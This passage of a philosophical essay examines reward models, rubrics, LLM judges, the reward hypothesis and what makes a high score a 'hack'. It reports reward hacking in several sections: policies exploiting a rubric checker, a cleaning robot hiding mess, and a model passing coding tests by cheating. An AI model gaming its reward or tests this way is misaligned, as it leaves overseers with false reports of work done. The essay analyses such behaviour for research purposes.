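A stated purpose can be relevant and still not affect a model's judgement. In the essay case, the purpose is the only thing that makes one reply better than the other. Similarly, someone who has just learned what hygrometers are for still can't pick out a good one unless he can check its readings. A developer therefore can't assume that writing a purpose into the input will make it affect the score. To find out, she has to change the purpose and see whether the score changes.

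### Constitutions and rubrics

Developers can also write down a standard once and use it to produce preference data. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced this method in *Constitutional AI*. They replaced human choices about harmlessness with a *constitution*, a list of roughly ten principles in ordinary English. They first had a language model criticise and rewrite its own replies. For example, after the model recommended an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi, they asked it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the reply and then remove it. Next, a model chose the better of two replies according to a principle, and these choices became training data for a reward model. The data about helpfulness still came from people's choices.

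This is close to the order the prior-account claim requires, since the principles existed before any of the choices. But the principle in the wifi example mostly lists things to avoid and doesn't explain what a reply is for. It also relies on the model already understanding words like "harmful", so much of the background remained unwritten. Bai and colleagues say that developers can't avoid choosing principles, "even if they remain hidden or implicit".

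A *rubric* is usually more specific, and often lists criteria for a single request. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes how to turn one into a score. If $a_k$ is 1 when the reply meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric for the visitor's request gives a weight of 3 to reaching the post office, 2 to taking the quickest route, and 1 to naming every turning clearly. The direct route meets all three criteria and scores 1. The river route misses one and scores 4/6, or about 0.67. If she wants a pleasant walk, we can replace the criterion about speed with one about scenery, and the two scores change places. Unlike a score from comparisons, a score of 1 has a meaning of its own, which is that the reply met every criterion. (A score of 1 on an easy rubric may still be worth less than 0.8 on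 a hard one.)

According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning for tasks where no program can check the answer. But a rubric can be less complete than the unwritten standard it replaces, leaving out things that people would notice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with rubric scores as the reward. Some policies learned to exploit the model that checked the criteria, for example by getting credit for a criterion with several parts when they had satisfied only some of them. A stronger checker reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Even strong checkers sometimes favoured replies that judges without a rubric rated worse overall.

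### Criteria that a model writes for itself

A *generative reward model* writes out reasons before it gives a verdict. Some also write their own criteria. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-GRM, whose developers trained it to produce principles suited to each case. Such models are a good test of the prior-account claim because they write an account before the verdict instead of being given one.

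Systems differ in when they write the criteria. The system in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) writes them from the request alone, after working out what the user wants, what a competent reader would expect, and how a reply could fail while seeming relevant. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a model writes criteria after reading both replies, and the researchers use them to check written critiques. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts from a pair whose winner is already known and has a model explain why it won. That explanation might help with later cases, but it can't have guided the original choice.

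*RubricBench*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), compares self-written criteria with criteria written by people. It contains 1,147 pairs of replies, and experts wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the replies. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs. In many of them, the worse reply is longer, better formatted or more confident. The table shows how often four models chose the better reply:

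| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The human rubrics seem to help mainly because they include requirements that nobody stated. For instance, a walking tour for elderly people should have places to rest. We can infer this from what the tour is for and who will be on it, so the purpose claim has some support here.

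The models often missed requirements of this kind. One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which isn't possible. The human rubric required the reply to admit this and say which cases the code would cover. The model's rubric treated "all the cases" as a literal requirement and also called for particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned. It therefore favoured a program that falsely claimed to be complete over an honest partial solution. One method that Zhang and colleagues tested generated about 15 criteria per request, 73% of which matched nothing in the human rubric.

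On more ordinary comparisons, self-written criteria can make a model's judgement worse. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports averages on three general tests of reward models. A language model scored 87.0 when judging without a rubric and 78.5 when using rubrics it wrote itself. A conventional reward model that returns only a number scored 90.3. The paper attributes the drop to poor criteria displacing an overall impression that already captures most of what matters in these tests. If a judgement had to start from an explicit account, we wouldn't expect the model that returns only a number to score highest.

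### Do the criteria guide the verdict?

Writing criteria before judging raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 19 points on the hard pairs and seems to have lowered accuracy on the ordinary ones. If a model always ignored its criteria when reaching a verdict, writing them should make no difference to accuracy, so the criteria probably do affect some verdicts. However, some of the change could come from the extra reasoning rather than the criteria themselves.

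The effect of human rubrics is clearer, because only the source of the rubric changed while the models, replies and procedure stayed the same. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) instead kept six rubrics fixed and changed which of three Claude models applied them. Between 98.6% and 99.5% of the verdicts stayed the same. This suggests the rubrics determined most of the verdicts, but the three models come from one company and may also share much of their unstated background.

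However, Zhang and colleagues found judges that identified a violation and then disregarded it. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge flagged one reply for not providing this, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept medical replies the same and reversed the criterion, which should turn a pass into a fail or vice versa. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for replies written by one model and 32.2% for replies written by another. But the judge, a small version of Qwen, changed its verdict in only 37.7% of cases when the researchers reversed the reply instead. It seems to have been bad at the task in general, not just inclined to ignore criteria. The researchers also supplied the criteria, so we can learn little from the result about criteria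 that a model writes for itself.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' reasons were good ones by comparing them with the reasons people gave for the same verdicts. In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the human expert took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both agreed with the expert on which reply was better. The larger model, o3, pointed out that the other reply exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. The smaller model praised the winning reply's emoji and layout, and gave none of the expert's four reasons. The best models in the study recovered only about 40% of people's reasons.

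This shows that a right verdict can come with poor reasons, but it doesn't show what caused the verdict. A model, like a person, could list an expert's reasons without having used them. Results from training models on their reasons may be more informative. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only when both its verdict and its reasons were good, and its verdicts became 3 points more accurate on one test and 7 on another than those of a model trained on verdicts alone. *Judging the Justification* (2026) reports a gain of up to 14.8 points in how often a model gives the right verdict regardless of which reply comes first. So reasons and verdicts are connected, at least in training. A more direct test would be to let a model write its criteria, change one of them, and see whether the verdict changes.

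Even if self-written criteria guide the verdict, they would give only limited support to the prior-account claim, because the model needs some grasp of the request before it can write suitable criteria. We can tell when its criteria for the database converter are bad without consulting another rubric. If every judgement required an explicit account first, judging the criteria suitable would require one too, and so on without end.

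### Judging advice against the user's goal

Sometimes the user says what she wants. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) imagine someone who has lost her job, has two months of savings, and asks what to do first. A reply that tells her to take her time and lean on her friends may be kind and true, but it doesn't answer her question, a failure Ariel and Laban call *goal displacement*. To detect it, raters imagine deleting every sentence that only offers support and judge whether the rest is still a proper answer.

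The benchmark contains 230 scenarios, and in 35 of them the user wants only comfort. If someone says "I just need to vent", a list of practical steps is the wrong reply. DeepSeek-V3 never offered comfort at the expense of substance in the 130 scenarios designed to elicit that mistake, but it gave unwanted practical advice in 22.9% of the 35 comfort scenarios. A judge therefore has to know which kind of reply the user wants, because a fixed preference for practical replies would be as unreliable as a fixed preference for warm ones.

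In other scenarios, the user's goal conflicts with a fact, such as a deadline or an eligibility rule. A good reply tells her that her plan won't work and suggests an alternative. This frustrates her stated goal but presumably serves her reason for having it. Ariel and Laban also count a warning that a plan is unsafe as relevant to the user's goal. A defender of the purpose claim would agree, since people generally want to stay safe. A critic could say that the assistant owes her the warning whether or not it serves anything she wants.

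The benchmark mainly tests assistants, but Ariel and Laban also tried two language models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, as judges. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Two people from outside the project rated how badly comfort had displaced substance. Their agreement was 0.79 with each other and, taken together, 0.82 with Ariel and Laban. The two models' average scores agreed much less with these outsiders, at 0.49. The models did better, at 0.72, when judging whether a reply had acknowledged the fact that stood in the user's way. Ariel and Laban therefore recommend using such judges to screen new assistants, but rely on people for the comparisons they publish.

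## Is the reward itself the purpose, or a measure of something else?

Ariel and Laban could tell when a kind reply had missed the user's goal, because the user had made the goal clear. A policy in training usually has no such check. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely whether or not they help anybody. Someone might therefore say that getting a high score is the policy's purpose, not a measure of how well it serves that purpose.

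The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Sutton holds that we can understand every goal or purpose as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", which is the reward. A scalar is a single number. The cumulative sum is the total of these numbers over time, and the expected value is the average of that total across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

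This could mean only that, for any purpose, there is some reward that a system would maximise by pursuing it. It could also mean, more boldly, that having a purpose consists in maximising a reward, and only on this second reading is the reward itself the purpose.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) adopt something like the first reading in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who thinks of a task and then devises a reward to get a learner, Bob, to do it. They treat the reward as a way of expressing the task, and ask separately what a task is. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes a similar distinction, borrowed from linguistics and logic, between how an agent represents a goal and what that representation means.

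Finding a reward that fits a purpose can be very easy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is for a system to behave in one particular way, we can give it +1 whenever it does and −1 whenever it doesn't. An assistant giving directions would get +1 for the right ones and −1 for any others. That reward would work, but nobody could write it down without already knowing which directions are right.

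### When does a suitable reward exist?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a reward can express. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between *histories*, which are sequences of what an agent observes and does, and between lotteries that give each history some probability. A reward that depends only on the current step can express the goal exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

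1. **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, then tossing a coin between A and C is at least as good as tossing the same coin between B and C, and the reverse also holds.
4. **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
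5. **Temporal indifference.** An opening step can shrink the difference in value between two histories that might follow it, but can't reverse it.

The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. They guarantee that we can give every complete history a number, its utility. The fifth lets us build up that number one step at a time:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

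Here $t$ is the first step, $h$ is the history that follows, $r(t)$ is the reward for the step, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose one way of spending an afternoon is worth 10 and another is worth 4, and five minutes in a queue, worth −1, would come before either. With a discount of 1, the totals are 9 and 3. With a discount of 0.5, they are 4 and 1. Queueing first may narrow the gap between the two afternoons, but it can't make the second better than the first.

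Without the fifth condition, a designer could still reward each step for how much it adds to the utility of the history so far, but she would need to keep track of the whole history. A reward model that reads an entire conversation before scoring a reply is in roughly this position, so the first four conditions matter more for it than the fifth.

Bowling and colleagues also consider the case where the preferences belong to a designer, who may observe things the agent can't. The result carries over with small changes. In both cases, the theorem starts with somebody's preferences and derives a reward from them, so it doesn't show that the reward creates the goal. It also doesn't require an account of what the goal is for, because a goal here is just a pattern of preferences.

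### Goals that don't fit

Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. If always going north and always going east both earn the highest reward from every starting square, then north and east are both best moves on every square, so a robot that zigzags between them earns the highest reward too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds that no reward of this kind makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy.

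Besides these constructed cases, Abel and colleagues tested randomly chosen tasks in tiny environments, mostly with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, a reward could express only some of the tasks. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. If Alice's task stays the same while the reward has to change, it is hard to see how the reward could be the task.

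A reward also can't distinguish two policies that differ only in a situation that never arises. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because they define goals by what happens, and both policies lead to the same history. Still, someone might reasonably want an assistant that *would* refuse to help a stalker find his victim, even if no stalker ever asks.

Goals with limits can violate the third condition. Suppose a developer wants the most useful assistant, provided that on average no more than 1 answer in 100 is false. Policy A has a usefulness of 6 and gives 1 false answer in 100. Policy B has a usefulness of 8 but gives 2, so she prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss will decide between the policy she picks and a cautious policy C, which has a usefulness of 3 and never gives a false answer. With A, she can expect a usefulness of 4.5 and 0.5 false answers per 100. With B, she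 can expect 5.5 and 1. Both are within her limit, so now she prefers B. No reward can produce both preferences. We could tell her to replace the limit with an amount of usefulness to subtract for each false answer, but then she would have a different goal.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to the first condition because it rules out goals that people can't compare. Someone torn between justice and mercy may not regard them as equally good. If she did, making one option slightly more merciful would settle the choice, and often it doesn't. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that one number can combine several goals, but argues that an animal's drives don't work like quantities to maximise. An animal must meet minimum requirements to survive, such as not getting too hot or too dry, and plenty of food won't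 make up for a lack of water.

A defender of the bolder reading could say that preferences which break the conditions aren't purposes. That seems plausible for someone whose preferences are circular, but much less so for a developer who sets a limit on false answers, because her purpose is clear even though no total of rewards expresses it.

### Valuing without an account of purpose

The philosopher Julia Haas uses reinforcement learning to explain how minds work. In *The Evaluative Mind* (2023), she argues that the mind constantly treats things as better or worse, and that this *valuation* guides what we look at, remember and do. Valuation happens below the level of conscious intentions, so we can value something without saying, or even thinking about, what it is for.

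Her most striking evidence comes from *binocular rivalry*. If experimenters show a different picture to each eye, people see the two pictures alternately. They tend to see a picture first, or for longer, if it has come with a reward, even though they presumably have no theory about which picture they ought to see.

This counts against the prior-account claim if selecting a picture in this way is a kind of evaluation. It has less bearing on the purpose claim, because Haas says valuation depends on goals and context. Coffee is valuable in the morning to somebody who wants a productive day, but not late at night to somebody who wants to sleep. So a goal can affect what we value without our stating it. Haas also declines to defend the stronger view that valuation comes before perception and thought.

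Nobody assigns an animal a reward score, and how it comes to find anything rewarding is a difficult question. By contrast, Haas notes that machine learning researchers design the reward to communicate what they want the system to achieve. So even if animals can value things without anybody having a purpose in mind, a reward model is a poor example of this.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, thinks researchers have run together two jobs that reward does. One is to teach. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese. A standard learning rule calculates the error in what the mouse expected:

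$$\delta = [r + V(s')] - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the value the mouse expects after hearing the sound, $r$ is the reward from the cheese, and $V(s')$ is the value it expects afterwards. If the mouse expected nothing, gets a reward of 1 from the cheese, and expects nothing more, the error is 1. The mouse then expects more when it next hears the sound. Here, reward is used to correct the mouse's expectations. Its other role is as the mouse's ultimate goal. The usual theory uses the same number for both.

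De Font-Reaulx argues that treating reward as the purpose leads to problems. If an animal is after the reward signal itself, its ideal life would be to press a button that produces the signal, which researchers call *wireheading*. If reward instead consists in achieving our goals, such as proving a theorem, we would need some earlier goal to explain how people learn to care about theorems.

He answers that reward signals are evidence about a quantity he calls *basic value*. He compares them to the light reaching the eye, which we use to work out how far away something is, though we aren't trying to see a particular pattern of light. A signal that someone produces by pressing a button is like an optical illusion, and we can disregard it once we know where it comes from. We can also correct our valuations by reasoning. For example, somebody who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading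 that it has 600 calories.

If we think of a reward model this way, its score for reply A is evidence that A gives good directions, and evidence can mislead. A system with information that the post office had moved could disregard the high score. But ordinary training adjusts the policy to raise the score and doesn't give the policy a separate quantity to estimate. De Font-Reaulx also points out that learning can fail if the signals systematically mislead, as when someone who needs a healthy diet is rewarded by the taste of sugar.

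De Font-Reaulx's theory doesn't explain what would make a valuation correct. It defines basic value by what it does in the mind, which is to regulate motivation. His example is Kurt, who pursues holiness. We can explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing in the world is holy. Similarly, treating a score as evidence doesn't settle whether it is evidence of what raters prefer, what the visitor needs, or what the designer wants.

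### A number and an instruction to maximise it

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the scores could be marks for quality or minutes of delay, so the numbers alone don't show whether higher is better. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, say that a reward function provides a standard only "together with the implicit call to maximize". With that instruction, we can call an action good or bad by whether its reward is positive or negative, and right if it belongs to the policy with the highest total reward. An action can be bad in itself but right overall, as when an assistant annoys a user with a question that leads to a much better answer.

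With a reward model trained on comparisons, a positive score doesn't make a reply good, because the zero is arbitrary.

The instruction to maximise reward also doesn't ensure that the standard is decent. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early example in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. In one possible situation, baking a cake earns a reward of 1. In the other, killing three people earns 3. The agent's best policy is to ask which situation it is in and then act accordingly. The example's designers called the reward an ethical utility function, even though by its standard killing three people can be right.

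The main complaint about using a single reward is that it allows an action to be good or bad in only one respect. Smoking a cigarette is pleasant but unhealthy, and going for a run is healthy but uncomfortable. A designer could give smoking a reward of −2 and running a reward of 3, but these numbers don't show what is good or bad about either.

 

A rubric can add up marks for accuracy, speed and clarity, so a single number can reflect all three, and that may be all a policy needs to improve. The total hides the separate marks, but this matters only when somebody wants to know why a reply scored well or wants to weight the criteria differently for another user.

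Combining different kinds of judgement in one reward can also make it unclear what the standard is. One research project trained an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, partly by learning a second reward from demonstrations. That reward combined points for playing well with penalties that were meant to be ethical. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral, because the system contains no separate moral standard. They prefer systems with several rewards, one for each value, but note that a fixed ranking of the values would not suit every case. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another case a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

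### Standards that come with a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI system should aim at standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than at preferences, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. On this view, a rater's choice is best treated as evidence of what those standards require.

A pupil who asks an AI tutor for the answer to an exercise may prefer a reply that gives it to him, while a good tutor would offer a hint. The AI tutor should give him the answer if his preference is the target, but if his preference is only evidence of what good tutoring is, a developer can decide that it reflects what pupils find convenient instead.

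*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that learning a reward can work for narrow tasks, where people are willing to weigh everything they care about on one scale. Giving directions to the post office is probably such a task. But people's preferences change and depend on context, which makes them a poor target for an assistant that does many things.

A role can have bad requirements, as Pigden's example of fathers suggested. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate its standards, which should help, although people can agree on a bad standard. Some requirements of a role also don't concern what a particular reply is for. For example, a doctor's assistant has to keep patients' secrets even when revealing one would answer the question perfectly. Role-specific standards therefore support the implicit-background claim more clearly than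 the purpose claim.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes representing such standards with "thick" models of value, which would distinguish what people lastingly value from what they happen to want at the moment, and take account of the social setting in which they choose. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a system that learns people's values needs to represent *why* they value an outcome, such as eating vegetables for the sake of health. That would restore purpose to the record for things that people value as means, but it wouldn't explain why they value the ends.

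### Means and ends in a practice

*After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient, questions whether we can separate means from ends so neatly. It argues that rational people take part in *practices*, such as mathematics or friendship, rather than directing their actions at final goals. Each practice has its own ways of judging what people do. Talking openly is a way for friends to become closer, for example, but it is also part of what friendship is.

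The essay relies on the mathematician Terence Tao's description of good mathematics. Tao lists qualities such as elegance and rigour, but thinks the best work is also part of a larger story and leads to more good work. He mentions an "undefinable sense" that a piece of mathematics is "on to something". If he is right, mathematicians can recognise good work without a complete account of what makes it good, and their idea of good work develops as they do more of it. A score fixed in advance might then measure a standard that mathematicians have since revised.

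The essay's slogan is to promote $x$ "$x$-ingly", for instance to promote kindness kindly. The essay suggests choosing actions by adding two scores, one for how kind the action is and a smaller one for how much kindness it will lead to. Suppose the first score is capped at 10 and the second at 3. A cruel act that makes everyone kinder might score 1 + 3 = 4, while an ordinary kind act might score 8 + 1 = 9. The caps prevent a huge amount of future kindness from justifying cruelty now.

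This is still a number to maximise, so one can reject a sharp division between means and ends without giving up scores. But somebody has to judge how kind an act is, and the formula doesn't explain how. The essay also admits that it is hard to say where a practice stops. A mathematician may need to open a computer program or take a bus to her office, but we wouldn't want an AI mathematician to use up the Earth to get more computing power. The essay's answer is that virtues such as kindness and honesty should govern every practice, but those standards don't depend on what mathematics is for.

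### When is a high score a hack?

*Agent-centric learning* (2025) mentions a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of collecting it. If the robot's reward depends on how much mess a camera can see, hiding the mess earns as much reward as removing it. Developers call this *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores highly but fails at the task the score was meant to measure.

If reward defines purpose, it is hard to explain what went wrong, because the robot got the highest reward available and so did its job perfectly. We need a standard other than the score to call its behaviour a hack.

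*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) suggests where that standard comes from. An oak tree grows and reproduces by its nature, but a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie thinks AI systems are like beds in this respect, even when their purpose is to maximise a reward. Different people can give the same system different purposes. The robot's owner wants a clean room, while the company that made it may want a good review.

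Fourie reports a classification of the ways a reward can differ from the one its designers wanted. The reward can include the right things but give them the wrong weights, as when a score for directions gives speed far more weight than accuracy. It can use the wrong feature to represent something, such as the number of words in place of the time the walk takes. Or it can apply the right measure too narrowly, for example by checking accuracy only in the town centre. Each description compares the reward with a better one, so none makes sense if the existing reward is the whole purpose.

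The better standard needn't always concern purpose. Suppose the robot cleans the room perfectly by throwing the rubbish into the neighbour's garden. It has achieved what its owner wanted, but it has wronged the neighbour. We could say that cleaning was meant to include proper disposal, or that the robot broke a rule. Both judgements rely on something the reward left out.

### Would fresh ratings be enough?

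Someone who doubts that we need an account of purpose could reply that we can discover hacks by asking people again. If raters are shown what is under the sofa, they will stop approving of the robot, without anyone having to explain to them what cleaning is for. On this view, a hack is just behaviour that scores highly but gets low ratings when people look more carefully.

People often recognise a cheat at once and only later work out what was wrong with it. This is a good reply to the claim that judging behaviour requires a prior account of what it is for. It also fits how reward models are usually tested, against choices they haven't seen.

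But fresh ratings also rely on background assumptions about what is relevant. Somebody had to think of looking under the sofa rather than at the colour of the robot's cloth. When the new ratings disagree with the old ones, somebody also has to decide which to trust. We trust the raters who saw the hidden mess because they knew something relevant that the earlier raters didn't. A rater who learned that the robot was expensive would also know more, and might mark it down for that, but we wouldn't conclude that the robot had been hacking its reward.

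The second group might also have been following different instructions. If raters in the Enduro experiment switched from rewarding overtaking to rewarding drivers that stay level with other cars, they would give low ratings to a driver that had scored well before, even though it hadn't cheated. To tell a hack from a change of standard, we need to know which standard was supposed to apply.

We could ask a third group to decide, but the same questions would arise about them. At some point we have to rely on a standard we haven't derived from ratings. People can share such a standard without stating it, so this reply supports the implicit-background claim but not the prior-account claim.

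### Three results from the same tests

The choice of standard can change a result even when nobody disputes what a model did. Suppose testers give a model 100 programming tasks, one run for each, and check its work automatically. It completes 40 tasks honestly, passes another 30 by cheating, and fails the remaining 30. Its success rate depends on how the testers treat the runs in which it cheated:

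| Treatment of runs with cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 out of 100, or 40% |
| Discard them | 40 out of 70, or about 57% |
| Count them as successes | 70 out of 100, or 70% |

The model behaves the same way in every row, but the testers could report either that it fails most of the tasks or that it passes most.

How to score runs in which the model cheats depends on what someone wants to know. A company that plans to give the model a week's work should count cheating as failure, because the work wouldn't get done. Someone who wants to know how often the model can pass an automatic check by any means has a reason to count it as success. Discarding the runs makes the model look more capable than it is if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise do, because that removes many of its failures.

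The same choice arises in training. If developers reward runs that pass by cheating, they teach the model to cheat. They may be able to recognise the cheating from the rules of each task alone, but to choose among the three success rates, testers would also have to know what the figure is for.
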